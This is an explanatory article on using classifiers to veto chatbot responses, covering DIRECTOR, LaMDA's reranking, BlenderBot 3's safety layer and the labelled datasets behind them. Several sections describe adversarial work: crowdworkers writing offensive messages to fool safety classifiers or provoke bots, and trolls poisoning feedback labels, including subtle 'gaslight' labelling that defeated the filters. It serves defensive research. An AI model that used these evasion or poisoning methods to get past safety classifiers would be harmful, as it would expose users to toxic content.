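# Classifier-guided decoding for dialogue models: using a learned classifier to veto generated responses

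## What does it mean for a classifier to veto a response?

When Meta released the public chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, it also described DIRECTOR, a method that generates responses using a language model and a classifier. The language model continues a text with words that are likely to come next. The classifier has learned from examples of good and bad responses to estimate which kind a text is. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the announcement of the chatbot, states that the two mechanisms "must agree" to generate a sentence.

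DIRECTOR is a form of classifier-guided decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-generation methods, uses that name for procedures in which a classifier influences a language model's output as it generates text. The strongest such influence is a veto, in which the classifier's score keeps a word or a whole response from reaching the user, however likely it is under the language model. Whether the language model and the classifier "agree" is calculated from the numbers each produces, and the calculation can be strict or lenient.

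### From probabilities to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, the technical report behind the announcement, give the size of the chatbot's vocabulary as 51,200 tokens. At each step the model takes the conversation and the response so far, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1. The system picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response is therefore a product:

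P(response) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, and every factor also depends on the conversation that came before.

Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test again", and the response so far is "That is so". For the next token, the model might give "stupid" a probability of 0.50, "annoying" 0.30, "unlucky" 0.19 and "Tuesday" 0.01. Decoding is the procedure that turns such probabilities into a response by choosing tokens, and there are several common ways to do it.

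Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, here "stupid". Wang and colleagues explain that it can therefore miss a very probable continuation that follows a less probable first word. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping a fixed number of partial responses, extending each of them, retaining the most probable and finally returning the best complete one. The survey rates beam search as better suited to translation than to dialogue, where the right length varies a good deal, and notes that it tends to produce repetitive text. Chatbot developers have still used it. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) kept ten partial responses at a time, required at least 20 tokens and blocked repeated three-token sequences.

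Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so that "stupid" comes up half the time. Most systems narrow the draw:

- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "stupid" and "annoying" remain, at 0.625 and 0.375.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, only "Tuesday" drops out.
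- Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises "stupid" from 0.50 to about 0.66.

All of these rules still allow "stupid", and several make it more likely. They use only the model's probabilities, which reflect how typical a word is of the training text, not whether anyone would want to read it.

### Why the model cannot learn what not to write

The trouble goes back to training. A standard language model learns by minimising a quantity called the loss, which for a training text x₁, x₂, … is

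L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token that comes next in the training text. Training therefore teaches the model to imitate whatever that text contains. Xu and colleagues started from a model trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, which contains many insults.

Suppose somebody has collected ten thousand insulting responses and marked every one as bad. The formula has no place for the mark. The developers can add the insults to the training text, which makes insults more probable, or leave them out, in which case the model learns nothing from them. Standard training can use examples of what a model should generate but not examples of what it shouldn't, and *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) sets out to fill this gap.

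Leaving the bad text out of the training data still helps, but Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on clean text may respond badly to an offensive user, because it has never seen such language and chatbots often copy their input. A bigger model doesn't solve the problem either. *LaMDA* (2022), the report on Google's dialogue model of that name, compared versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found little gain in safety from size alone. The LaMDA team expected this, because training on the original text only improves prediction of the next token, and that text contains both safe and unsafe examples.

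The limit comes from the standard objective, which developers can change. Xu and colleagues, for instance, labeled each training example Safe or Unsafe, then fixed the label at Safe during generation. Another technique, unlikelihood training, directly lowers the probability of chosen tokens. A classifier is the more familiar tool, however, because it needs both good and bad examples in the first place. Its loss, −log P(correct label | text), works the same way whether the correct label is "good" or "bad".

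### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A classifier outputs a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a text belongs to a class. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from its machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter, where a score of 0.75 means a 75% likelihood that an email is spam. A mail program has to decide whether to put the email in the spam folder, so its developers choose a threshold, the score above which an email is treated as spam. Commercial tools often supply both a score and a decision. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a yes-or-no flag together with a score for each category of harm.

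Some classifiers score how harmful a text is, and others score how acceptable it is. In what follows, a high score means "acceptable", and the classifier vetoes any response that scores below the threshold.

In the failed driving test example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 could misjudge two complete responses. The first is "Damn, that test is a killer. Want to talk it through?" The words "damn" and "killer" bring its score down to 0.40, so the classifier flags it. This is a false positive, an acceptable response that the classifier flags. The second is "Maybe some people just aren't meant to drive." It contains no rude words, so it scores 0.80 and passes, although most people would find it unkind. This is a false negative, an unacceptable response that the classifier passes. Google uses the same terms for a genuine email in the spam folder and a spam email in the inbox.

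Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the classifier scored the unkind response higher than the friendly one. A threshold of 0.35 lets both through, while 0.85 vetoes both, along with every decent response that scores between 0.5 and 0.85. In general, raising the threshold lets through fewer bad responses but vetoes more good ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

Xu and colleagues note that a classifier that flags too many safe messages spoils the conversation, while one that misses unsafe messages lets toxic language in. False positives can also include the responses that a safety system is meant to produce. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, warns that a refusal can itself trigger a flag. For example, a refusal to explain how to build a weapon still mentions weapons, so a classifier may flag it.

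The right threshold depends on whose standards the classifier is meant to apply. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of safety classifiers that label text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The team tested both modes on collections of responses that people had already labelled by different standards, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. For the largest classifier, switching from strict to loose lowered F1 from 70.5 to 64.2 on one collection, SafeRLHF, and raised it from 92.1 to 93.7 on another, XSTest.

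A score of 0.6 from one classifier also need not mean the same as 0.6 from another, because scores can depend on the balance of safe and unsafe examples in the training data. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen Team raised the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1, and the classifier then labelled some borderline texts safe that it had previously labelled unsafe.

### Hard and soft vetoes

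With both sets of numbers in hand, "agree" can have an exact meaning. It can in fact have two.

A hard veto removes every response that scores below the threshold, and the classifier does not affect the choice among the rest. Google's LaMDA worked this way. The model generated several complete candidate responses to the same conversation, removed those whose safety score fell below a threshold, and then ranked the rest for quality. A candidate that barely passed on safety could still be chosen if it was the most sensible and interesting. A hard veto also needs a fallback, such as a stock phrase, for when no candidate passes.

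A soft veto has no threshold. It multiplies the two probabilities, and the reason lies in Bayes' rule. The aim is to find the probability of the next token given that the text is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the token according to the language model, times the probability that the text is acceptable once that token is in place. Arora and colleagues add an exponent, the guidance weight γ:

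P(token) = (1/Z) × P_LM(token) × P_class(acceptable)^γ

P_LM is the language model's probability for a token, and P_class is the classifier's score for the text with that token added. Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When γ = 0, the classifier has no effect, and a larger γ penalizes low-scoring tokens more. In DIRECTOR, a single network computes both P_LM and P_class, but the formula doesn't require this.

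The driving-test example below uses invented classifier scores. The hard veto has a threshold of 0.5. The soft veto uses γ = 5, as Arora and colleagues did in their best model for avoiding toxic responses.

| Next token | Language model | Classifier score | After hard veto | After soft veto, γ = 1 | After soft veto, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| annoying | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
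| unlucky | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Tuesday | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The hard veto removes "stupid" and keeps the other tokens in their old proportions, while the soft veto changes all the proportions. At γ = 5, "unlucky" overtakes "annoying" only because its classifier score is slightly better. "Tuesday" is inoffensive but makes no sense, so it stays rare, since a token needs a fair score from both models to be likely. Its share still grows with γ, because a higher γ gives the classifier more weight relative to the language model, and the language model is what keeps the sentence coherent.

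A soft veto never reduces a probability to zero, and it may have little effect when the language model strongly favors a word the classifier scores low. If "stupid" had started at 0.98 and "annoying" at 0.02, with the same classifier scores, the system would still choose "stupid" about 86% of the time at γ = 1 and about 0.15% of the time at γ = 5. Meta's phrase "must agree" therefore overstates what the formula requires, since the language model's preference can still override the classifier's, how often depending on γ.

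The public BlenderBot 3 did not use this formula. Meta's announcement presents DIRECTOR as part of its approach, but Shuster and colleagues state that the released version did "not yet" use it. The chatbot that people tried in August 2022 used a hard veto instead. A separate safety classifier and a list of keywords checked each response before it appeared, and if either flagged the response, the chatbot changed the subject.

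### Where a classifier can act

There are four points at which a classifier can intervene:

- On a finished response, the language model writes as usual and the check comes before anyone reads the result, which is how OpenAI tells developers to use its moderation scores.
- At each token, the classifier changes the probabilities before the system makes its choice, as in DIRECTOR.
- On a response midway, a streaming classifier such as StreamGuard, the subject of *Predict, Don't React* (2026), reads the text one token at a time and can raise a flag before the end.
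- In training, developers use the classifier to clean the data, as Xu and colleagues did, or to reward a model for responses that pass, as the Qwen Team did.

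## What are the classifiers taught to penalise?

A classifier learns what to penalise from the labels in its training data. Arora and colleagues trained DIRECTOR to avoid toxicity, contradiction and repetition. A later project at Meta added unhelpfulness. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, supplied most of the labels, and the instructions they received determined what counted as bad.

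### Toxicity

DIRECTOR's toxicity classifier was trained on three collections of labelled text. The oldest comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. For *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), crowdworkers labelled 115,737 of these comments. At least ten people answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" for each one. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and they lost access to the task if their accuracy on such questions fell below 70%.

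In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters saw a personal attack in only 0.9%. A classifier would learn little from so few bad examples, so Wulczyn and colleagues added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. A majority of raters saw an attack in 16.9% of these.

The raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.45, which is typical of crowdsourced work on abusive language. The researchers trained some classifiers on the majority's label and others on the fraction of raters who called a comment an attack, so that a comment seven out of ten raters called an attack was labelled 0.7 instead of 1. The classifiers trained on fractions did better, even at predicting the majority's label.

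Dialogue researchers have often used a later version of the data, Wikipedia Toxic Comments, from a 2018 competition. It has seven classes: non-toxic, toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) merged the last six into a single "offensive" class, so the label no longer distinguishes obscenities from threats. This class covers about 10% of the comments.

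Dinan and colleagues then collected messages of their own, telling workers to count a message as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation" with a stranger they had just met online. Workers first wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no other requirement, then tried to write another 3,000 that a classifier would mark as safe. After every 1,000 of these, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new messages, and workers had to fool both the new version and the original. Workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

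Workers trying to get past the classifier mostly stopped swearing. Profanity appears in 18.2% of messages from the simple task and 1.2% of those from the third adversarial round. The share of messages containing the word "not" rises from 2.8% to 9.8%, and figurative insults such as "snakes hiding in the grass" also became more common.

A classifier also needs examples of safe messages. Dinan and colleagues took theirs from ConvAI2, a set of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other, and had two workers confirm that each line was safe. They used nine safe messages for every offensive one, roughly the proportion in the Wikipedia data. Because the safe and offensive messages come from different tasks, a classifier could learn to separate them by differences in style that have nothing to do with offence.

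Almost all of these labels apply to a message on its own. This works because most insults and threats would offend in nearly any conversation. But some messages are harmful only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in reply to "Should I hurt myself?" Dinan and colleagues therefore collected 3,000 more messages by asking workers to continue a ConvAI2 conversation offensively without triggering the classifier. Workers found this easier than the third round, scoring 2.89 on average, because they could suggest something offensive without saying it outright. On these messages, including the earlier conversation in a classifier's input raised its F1 from 59.0 to 66.4.

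People wrote the offensive messages in all of this data. The third collection also contains toxic replies from chatbots. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to provoke it into saying something unsafe. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. Raters marked about 40% of the messages as offensive, and bots had written a third of those.

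When the researchers told the workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, the bots gave more unsafe replies and the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. Still, the bots answered about a third of offensive messages with something offensive, compared with 12.9% of safe ones.

After each reply, the worker estimated what share of the population would find it unsafe: nearly none, under 10%, under 50%, or at least half. Three other people then judged the reply separately. It was labelled unsafe if the worker chose "at least half", or if at least two of the four raters voted it unsafe. Any answer from the worker above "nearly none" counted as an unsafe vote, so if the worker chose "under 10%" and one other person called the reply unsafe, it was labelled unsafe. The rule gives the worker extra weight because someone taking part in a conversation usually pays closer attention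 than someone reading it afterwards. The labels reflect what these raters, who were English speakers in the United States, found offensive.

On conversations held back for testing, a classifier trained on the new data as well as the older collections reached an F1 of 80.8, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without it. A version that saw only the final message still scored 78.3, so most of the toxicity that a classifier can detect is visible in the reply itself, even when people are trying to trick a chatbot.

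### Contradiction

A contradiction label has to describe a message together with its conversation, because two messages can each be acceptable alone and still contradict each other. For example, a chatbot might say it is a stay-at-home mother and later say it has no children.

DIRECTOR's contradiction classifier was trained on DECODE, a dataset from *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020). Crowdworkers read part of an existing conversation and added one or two messages, the last of which had to contradict something the same speaker had said earlier. They also marked the earlier messages that it contradicted. To qualify, workers had to judge five conversations correctly. Each could write at most 20 examples, because a few prolific writers might otherwise have filled the dataset with their own habits.

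Workers wrote 17,713 contradictory conversations this way. Three other people checked some of them. For validation and testing, Nie and colleagues kept the 4,121 on which all three agreed. The training examples had no such check. For the non-contradictory class, they took an equal number of ordinary conversations of similar length from the same sources.

They also built a test of whether a classifier compares messages. In 2,011 of the contradictory conversations, they deleted the earlier lines that the last message contradicted. The last message stayed the same, but the correct label changed to "no contradiction". A classifier that had only learned what contradictory messages tend to sound like would mislabel these conversations.

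DECODE's main limitation is that people wrote its contradictions on purpose, while chatbots contradict themselves by accident. Nie and colleagues therefore also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the bot contradicting itself, and used them only for testing.

### Repetition

A program can find repetition, so human labellers aren't needed. Arora and colleagues generated continuations of many texts with GPT-2, an older language model that often repeats itself. A program then searched the continuations for repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens) and labelled each token by whether it belonged to one.

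If each word is a token and n = 3, the sentence "I was glad to hear it and I was glad to help" contains two repeated sequences, "I was glad" and "was glad to". The program labels the words in those sequences bad and "help" good. Arora and colleagues tried n = 3 and n = 4, as well as a version that penalised repeats of up to four tokens and gave longer repeats more weight.

These labels are consistent and easy to produce, but they record only that a sequence recurs, which is not always a fault. For example, a response that mentions the Bank of England twice repeats a three-word sequence. Some newer safety classifiers also need less human labelling because they are trained on examples that language models generate from written rules.

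The repetition labels also suit a method like DIRECTOR, which needs a score for every token, because they already apply to single tokens. The toxicity and contradiction labels apply to whole messages, so Arora and colleagues copied each message's label to all of its tokens. If "You are an idiot" is labelled toxic, then "You", "are" and "an" all count as bad, although only "idiot" is insulting. The classifier has to learn from many examples that "are" appears in good and bad messages alike, while "idiot" appears mostly in bad ones.

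Most of the toxicity data consists of single messages, but the network's input is a conversation followed by a response. Arora and colleagues therefore used each message twice, as both the conversation and the response. They also tried two alternatives, leaving the conversation empty or training only on examples with a real one, but duplicating the message gave the best results on validation data.

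### Unhelpfulness

A user who asks a chatbot about places to stay in Nassau might get a list of popular hotels. The reply isn't toxic, contradictory or repetitive, and it might satisfy a couple on honeymoon, but it wouldn't satisfy a parent looking for a resort with activities for children. Nothing in the reply shows which of them is asking. The earlier conversation may help, but people don't always say everything they want.

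This is why labels for unhelpfulness have to come from someone who knows the purpose of the conversation. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) designed their dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), to meet this requirement. Before anyone talked to a chatbot, 152 crowdworkers proposed topics, gave three tasks for each, and described how they would decide whether the chatbot had completed them, which produced 1,108 kinds of task.

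The descriptions show how much the standard varies. For the Nassau task, the chatbot had to list only child-friendly resorts, with their star ratings and children's programmes. Someone who wanted gravel for a driveway expected the chatbot to ask about the driveway's length, the local area and the budget before recommending anything, though many users would prefer an immediate answer.

Other workers then chose one of two randomly selected tasks and tried to complete it by talking to a chatbot, in most cases one that could search the internet. After every reply they marked whether they were satisfied. If they weren't, they explained the problem in their own words and chose what would have improved the reply:

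- a better search query, which the worker then wrote;
- better use of the search results, in which case the worker selected the relevant passage;
- something else, in which case the worker wrote a better reply.

The conversation continued with the correction in place, so that one bad reply didn't ruin the rest. The full dataset has over 210,000 messages in over 14,000 conversations. According to its published counts, about 57% of the chatbots' replies were in the "good" category, 12% needed a better search, 16% needed better use of the search results, and 15% had some other problem.

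Xu and colleagues had three people check each conversation, and at least two of the three agreed that the task was complete in 90.4% of cases. That figure reflects the quality of the human corrections as much as the chatbots' own ability. The satisfaction marks are also limited because workers were given tasks from a shared list, so they often judged replies against somebody else's aim. They knew more about that aim than an outside reader would, as did the crowdworkers who rated LaMDA's replies for being sensible and interesting, but less than someone who really had it, such as a parent planning a holiday.

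### How reliable is feedback from the public?

Feedback from real users is free and reflects what they want. When Meta released BlenderBot 3, it let users give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down and say whether a reply they disliked was inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or bad for another reason. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used this feedback to develop a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They analysed 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months, and 31% of the users in them had left feedback.

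Three crowdworkers judged whether each reply was good, and their majority verdict served as a check on how far the feedback could be trusted.

| User's feedback | Number of replies | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Other complaint | 5,195 | 70.5% |

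Crowdworkers checked every reply that users had flagged as inappropriate, and a sample from each of the other categories. They judged 45.8% of the "inappropriate" replies to be good. The other 54.2% may overstate how often they agreed with users that a reply was inappropriate, because they could judge a reply bad for any reason, such as being off topic.

Crowdworkers judged 17.5% of the replies without feedback to be bad, and replies that users had flagged as inappropriate were about three times as likely to be bad. But a classifier trained to treat every such flag as correct would learn to veto many acceptable replies.

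Malicious users explain only part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues looked separately at conversations in which the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, a rough sign that the user was being hostile or testing the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 50.0% of the "inappropriate" replies in these conversations to be good, compared with 44.0% in ordinary ones. If most of the wrong flags came from troublemakers, the gap should be much wider. Some of the disagreement probably reflects honest differences of opinion, and some may arise because the crowdworkers were reading somebody else's conversation, and a reply that looked fine to them may have been no use to the person who asked.

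### Filtering out trolls

Deliberately false feedback is still a danger, since it could teach a classifier to pass insults and veto polite replies. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to detect it. Their test, SafetyMix, takes correctly labelled messages from the Build it Break it Fix it data and assigns them to imaginary users. Some are helpers, who label everything correctly, and others are trolls, who reverse 80% of their labels in the basic version.

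Half the users in the main experiments were trolls, so about 40% of the labels were wrong. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. Ju and colleagues measured error on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally, so random guessing would give an error of 50%. With helpers alone, the classifier's error was 4%. With trolls included and no defence, it rose to 31%.

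The defences all begin with a cross-check. The researchers divide the training data into several parts, train a classifier on all but one, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeat this until every label has a prediction to compare it with. If the two disagree, the label may be false, but the classifier could also be wrong, which is fairly likely when it has learned from the same unreliable data.

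A user's whole record is stronger evidence than a single label. Anyone can disagree with the classifier once, but a user who disagrees with it on eight messages out of ten is probably a troll. The most successful method in the basic test discarded all data from users whose rate of disagreement was above a threshold, then removed any labels from the remaining users that didn't match the classifier's. This reduced the error to 12%. Removing every troll with perfect knowledge of who they were gave 8%, which is still above 4% because it leaves less data to learn from.

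Another method gives each label a trust score:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the cross-checking classifier gives it, and α sets how much that label counts relative to the user's record. Suppose a user marks a message as safe, and the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.1. With α = 0.5, the label scores 0.2 if the user's other labels average 0.3, and 0.5 if they average 0.9. A cutoff of 0.4 would remove the label in the first case and keep it in the second because the user's record is better.

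Ju and colleagues also tested other kinds of troll. "Safe" trolls mark everything as safe, lazy trolls give random labels most of the time, and "gaslight" trolls submit only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. The table gives the error for each.

| Method | Basic trolls | Safe trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove disputed labels | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
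| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then disputed labels | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Trust score | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Remove all trolls, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Removing whole users is less effective than it seems because it also discards their correct labels, and even a basic troll labels one message in five correctly. In the basic test, the combined method caught 83% of the troll examples, but they made up only 54% of what it removed. When there were no trolls, it raised the error from 4% to 5%.

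These filters made results worse against gaslight trolls, and no method that Ju and colleagues tried beat ordinary training. The cross-check depends on the classifier having learned the right answer from someone else, but gaslight trolls submit subtle messages that no helper has labelled. The classifier therefore has no correct examples to learn from and tends to agree with the trolls. Ju and colleagues consider this a realistic threat.

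SafetyMix also simplifies the problem, since every false label comes from an invented pattern of behaviour. Ju and colleagues tested the trust score on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 users and found that a user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. But those users had not labelled anything, so the test did not measure how well the score detects false labels.

The BlenderBot 3x project provides a more direct test, because Xu and colleagues filtered suspicious users out of a collection of 94,428 real thumbs up and thumbs down. This raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting whether people would judge a message good from 80.7% to 82.0%, a far smaller gain than in SafetyMix. We would expect a small gain if much of the disagreement in real feedback is honest, since removing trolls doesn't resolve it. A classifier trained on just 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers did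 better, reaching 88.8%, although crowdworkers had also labelled the test data, which gave it an advantage. Adding the filtered public feedback raised its accuracy to 89.2%.

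## How does a classifier judge a finished response?

The simplest way to use a trained classifier is to let the language model finish a response, then score the response before the user sees it. Scoring the whole text helps with a reply like "Stupid test! You'll pass next time", where the first word looks bad but the reply as a whole is fine.

If the score is too low, the system can replace the response with a prewritten one or sample another from the language model. It can also generate several candidates at the start and show the one with the best score, which is called reranking. A prewritten response interrupts the conversation. Resampling and reranking take more computation, and they work only if the language model can produce an acceptable response.

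### Drawing until a response passes

Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test again". The language model answers with an insult 60% of the time, "That's a shame" 30% of the time and "Which part went wrong?" 10% of the time. The classifier accepts only the last two. If the system discards every insult and draws again, it will show "That's a shame" 75% of the time and the question 25% of the time. "That's a shame" is still three times as common as the question, as it was before filtering.

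This holds in general. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces a complete response y, and let a be the total probability of all the responses that pass. A passing response can appear on the first draw, with probability p(y). It can appear on the second draw only if the first one failed, which has probability (1 − a) × p(y), and so on:

P(y is shown) = p(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = p(y) / a

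This hard veto on whole responses multiplies the probability of every passing response by 1/a, where a is the probability that a response from the model passes, and sets the probability of every other response to zero. The result is the model's own distribution restricted to the responses that pass. Statisticians call the procedure rejection sampling.

The system always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − a it has to start again, so the average number of draws, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − a) × N, which gives N = 1/a. In the example, a is 0.4, so the system needs 2.5 draws on average. If only 5% of responses pass, it needs 20 on average, and there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 responses will pass.

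Redrawing a response requires some randomness in decoding. Greedy decoding and beam search always give the same response to the same conversation, so a system that uses them must get an alternative response another way.

A more serious problem is that some of the responses that pass are unacceptable. Suppose a classifier passes 90% of acceptable responses and 10% of unacceptable ones, and the language model writes an acceptable response only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, 45 of the 50 acceptable ones pass, but so do 95 of the 950 unacceptable ones, so only 32% of the responses the user sees are acceptable. Generating more responses doesn't help, because each new one that passes has the same 32% chance of being acceptable. If half of the model's responses were acceptable, the same classifier would raise the figure to 90%.

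### When few candidates are acceptable

Nobody wants to wait for an unlimited number of draws, so developers usually limit them. Even a perfect classifier can then run out of things to choose from. If 5% of the model's responses are acceptable, the chance that all ten candidates are bad is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one is acceptable is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

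| Share of responses that are acceptable | Chance of at least one in 10 | Chance of at least one in 16 | Candidates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 15% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 56% | 59 |
| 20% | 89% | 97% | 14 |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |

So using a classifier on finished responses takes little compute when the language model is already fairly good and a lot when it's bad, which is when the classifier is needed most.

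The share of acceptable responses also varies between conversations, so an average can be misleading. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu and colleagues tested a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. Without any safety measures, 55.0% of its responses were acceptable. If the share were 55% in every conversation, ten candidates would almost always include a good one. But the average would be the same if the chatbot always answered well in 55% of the conversations and always badly in the rest, and then extra candidates would not help.

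The truth is probably in between. In one test conversation, a user says that old people are gross, and the chatbot agrees. A model that tends to agree with people may well produce ten versions of the same agreement. The test used only one response per conversation, so it can't show how often this happens.

### How LaMDA chose among candidates

Reranking always produces a response, even when every candidate is bad, so it is often combined with a threshold. Unlike rejection sampling, it also changes the relative probabilities of the responses that pass the threshold, because it favours those with the highest scores. The choice of score therefore matters, especially with many candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad response that the classifier scores highly.

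Google's LaMDA is a well-documented example of combining a threshold with reranking. The process started with crowdworkers' ratings. For the quality ratings, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and five other people rated whether each response was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. A response counted as having one of these qualities if at least three of the five said it did, but a response that wasn't sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting.

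For safety, people held another 8,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in others people tried to make the model break its safety rules. The rules cover much more than toxicity. For example, they forbid medical claims, financial advice and supporting or opposing a political candidate. Three people checked each response, and it counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation. A response could therefore pass even if two raters objected to it, as long as they cited different rules.

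The team then trained the same network that writes LaMDA's responses to predict these ratings. Each training example consists of a conversation, a response, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and the rating, and the loss applies only to the rating. To score a new candidate, the system adds the name of the quality after the response and computes the probability of the desired rating. This takes little extra compute because the network has already processed the conversation and the response, so only a few tokens remain.

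When a user sends a message, the system discards the candidates with low predicted safety and ranks the rest by

quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and shows the winner. According to the *LaMDA* report, the team chose the triple weight because it worked well for all of the measures. Sensibleness can't do the job alone, because dull answers do well on it. A trivial program with only two replies, "I don't know" for questions and "Ok" for statements, gets 70% for sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models.

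The next table applies the formula to four replies to the failed driving test. All the scores are invented, and the safety threshold is 0.5.

| Candidate | Safety | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damn, that test is a killer. Want to talk it through? | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 4.15 |
| Maybe some people just aren't meant to drive. | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 3.70 |
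| Which part went wrong this time? | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3.60 |
| That's a shame. | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.10 |

The first reply has the best quality, but the threshold removes it because of its language. The system then picks the unkind second reply, although the two replies below it have higher safety scores. A stricter threshold of 0.85 would remove the unkind reply too, and the system would ask which part went wrong.

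The LaMDA team also used the classifiers to score 2.5 million messages from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that were safe and of good quality, and trained the model further on those. This was meant to make high-quality candidates more common, according to Google's blog post on *LaMDA*.

Crowdworkers rated the results for the largest model:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
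| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |

The share of unsafe responses fell from 12.0% to 5.4% while quality rose, so the model didn't become safer by becoming evasive. Even the smallest LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, scored 93.8% on safety after all its extra training, higher than the largest model scored without any.

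These figures combine the effects of the filter and the extra training, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. The "before" model also reranked 16 candidates, using a score based on likelihood and length, so the figures don't show the gain over a model with no reranking. The safety test used conversations held out from the same collection as the training data, and the gain may be smaller on other kinds of conversation. LaMDA also still scored well below the crowdworkers' own replies on safety.

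### BlenderBot 3's safety layer

Meta's public chatbot took the simpler approach of replacing bad responses, using the safety classifier and keyword list mentioned earlier. Shuster and colleagues trained the classifier on three of the datasets covered earlier: the Wikipedia comments, the Build it Break it Fix it messages, and the conversations in which people provoked bots. Its input included the conversation as well as the latest message.

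Both checks ran on the user's messages as well as the chatbot's. If either flagged a message, the chatbot suggested a new topic. Meta handled a few subjects separately. If a user mentioned self-harm or a medical issue such as covid, the chatbot gave a message written for that situation.

The check on users' messages was meant to keep the chatbot out of difficult conversations. There was some reason for this, because when Shuster and colleagues tested the largest BlenderBot 3 without its safety layer, automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages but 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to provoke it.

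But those figures also mean that the tools flagged only a minority of its replies to the provocative messages. By changing the subject whenever a user's message looks unsafe, the system discards many good replies along with the bad ones. It can also change the subject on people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who writes "My boss called me a stupid cow today" is quoting an insult, and a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding would offer them little comfort.

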